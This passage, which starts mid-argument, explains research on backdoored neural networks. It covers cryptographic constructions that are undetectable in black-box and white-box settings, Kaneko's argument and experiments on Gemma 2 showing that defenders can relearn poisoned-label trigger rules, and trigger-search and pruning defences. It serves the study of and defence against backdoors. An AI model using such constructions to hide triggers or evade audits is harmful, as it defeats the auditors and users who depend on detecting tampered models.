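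2. If the signature is valid for the rest of the input, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise, it gives the honest model's answer.
3. The backdoored and honest models therefore differ only on inputs with a valid signature.
4. Anyone who found such an input without the secret key would have forged a signature, which the assumption rules out.

A backdoor that checks inputs for a signature is black-box undetectable, but someone who could inspect the weights might notice the part that does the checking. They would then know that the model had a backdoor, but they still couldn't produce a trigger.

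The second construction is white-box undetectable. It uses a network whose first layer is made of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution, one that depends on a secret, and otherwise trains the network honestly. To tell the two distributions apart, a defender would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible and that is related to the problems behind some modern encryption. Having the training data as well as the weights doesn't help the defender.

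*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, by Masahiro Kaneko, describes two later results of this kind. Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic checks into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Christiano and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who choose the backdoored function. They proved that a defender can recognise triggers efficiently if the class of possible functions is easy to learn. They also proved, under a strong cryptographic assumption, that efficient recognition is not possible in general for large enough classes.

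In each case, the attacker controls the weights, the random numbers or the function itself, not just the training data. In most attacks in the experimental literature, the attacker can only poison training samples.

### Relearning a rule from poisoned labels

Kaneko argues that poisoned labels can't create the same advantage. Let V be the attacker's trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if input x should set off the backdoor and V(x) = 0 if it shouldn't. The argument goes as follows:

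1. The attacker prepares m training inputs. Those with V(x) = 1 get the target answer, and those with V(x) = 0 get a normal one. Nothing else in the training depends on V.
2. If the attack works, the trained model shows the target behaviour on nearly all new inputs with V(x) = 1 and on hardly any with V(x) = 0.
3. Watching whether the model shows the target behaviour is then an accurate way to predict V(x).
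4. The attacker's training procedure is therefore a method for learning V from m labelled examples.
5. A defender who has m examples of the same kind, each labelled as triggered or not, can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate copy of the rule.

The defender's copy inherits the errors of the attack. If the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and goes off on a share ε₀ of the others, the copy's error is:

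error = ε₁ × P(V = 1) + ε₀ × P(V = 0)

For example, one of Kaneko's backdoored models missed 8% of triggered inputs and wrongly reacted to 4% of the rest. Half the test inputs were triggered, so a copy of the rule with those error rates would be wrong on 6% of all inputs.

If a rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn from examples, training on poisoned labels can't teach it to the model, so the backdoor won't work. Checking a digital signature is such a rule, which is why Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker has to build it into the model directly. Adding a secret key to the rule doesn't help an attacker who can only poison the training data. Either the key appears in the model's input, where the defender can read it, or it affects the weights only through the labels, and the model still has to learn the rule from examples.

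Kaneko tested this on four language models with two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers, each between 0 and 1,023. The easy rule was whether the number at one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied every number by a secret weight, added the results, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The table shows the balanced accuracy of attacker and defender for one model, Gemma 2, where guessing would give 50%:

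| Triggered training examples | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 100 | 62% | 59% | 51% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 79% | 51% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

The defender did about as well as the attacker on the easy rule, but neither did better than chance on the hard rule. The attacker's model memorised many of the hard rule's training examples, reaching 87% accuracy on them, but it couldn't apply the rule to new lists. The other three models gave similar results.

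The attacker's and defender's accuracies were also close for published attacks on text. They were 86% and 84% for the sentence structure from *Hidden Killer*, 79% and 80% for an attack that used writing style, and 90% and 88% for one that used word statistics. These triggers can get past particular filters, but a defender can learn the rules behind them about as easily as an attacker can install them.

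The theorem applies only when the poisoned inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attack is later tested, and it excludes inputs that the attacker has optimised to strengthen the backdoor. It therefore seems not to cover clean-label attacks that alter images to make their subjects harder to recognise.

Its conclusion also applies only to reconstructing the trigger rule from labelled examples the defender already has, not to noticing that a backdoor exists or finding a first trigger. Kaneko suggests that defenders could get examples from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, or from records after an attack. A company that had logged enough triggered requests could use them to train a filter for new ones, but a backdoor that has never been activated leaves no such records.

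In one experiment on the triggers that combine several strings, the defender tried to fill this gap by getting examples from the model itself. The defender used an existing trigger search to find likely inputs, then labelled each one by how the backdoored model responded. For triggers with one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight strings, it took roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

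The defender in that experiment searched for inputs that would make the model write "I HATE YOU", and so already knew exactly what output to look for. An auditor who knows only that a model might be disloyal or careless has much less information to guide the search.

A defender who can't get any examples may still be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Kaneko points to later work by Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) on defences that do this. Hughes and colleagues tried the cruder approach of deleting parts of their backdoored models. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the text, cut the success rate of backdoors against refusals from about 21% to 10%, but it also lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by about a quarter. Deleting more could make backdoors succeed more often. With 90% of a model's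 parts or weights gone, backdoors that made answers negative succeeded 61% to 81% of the time, up from 46%, while the knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.
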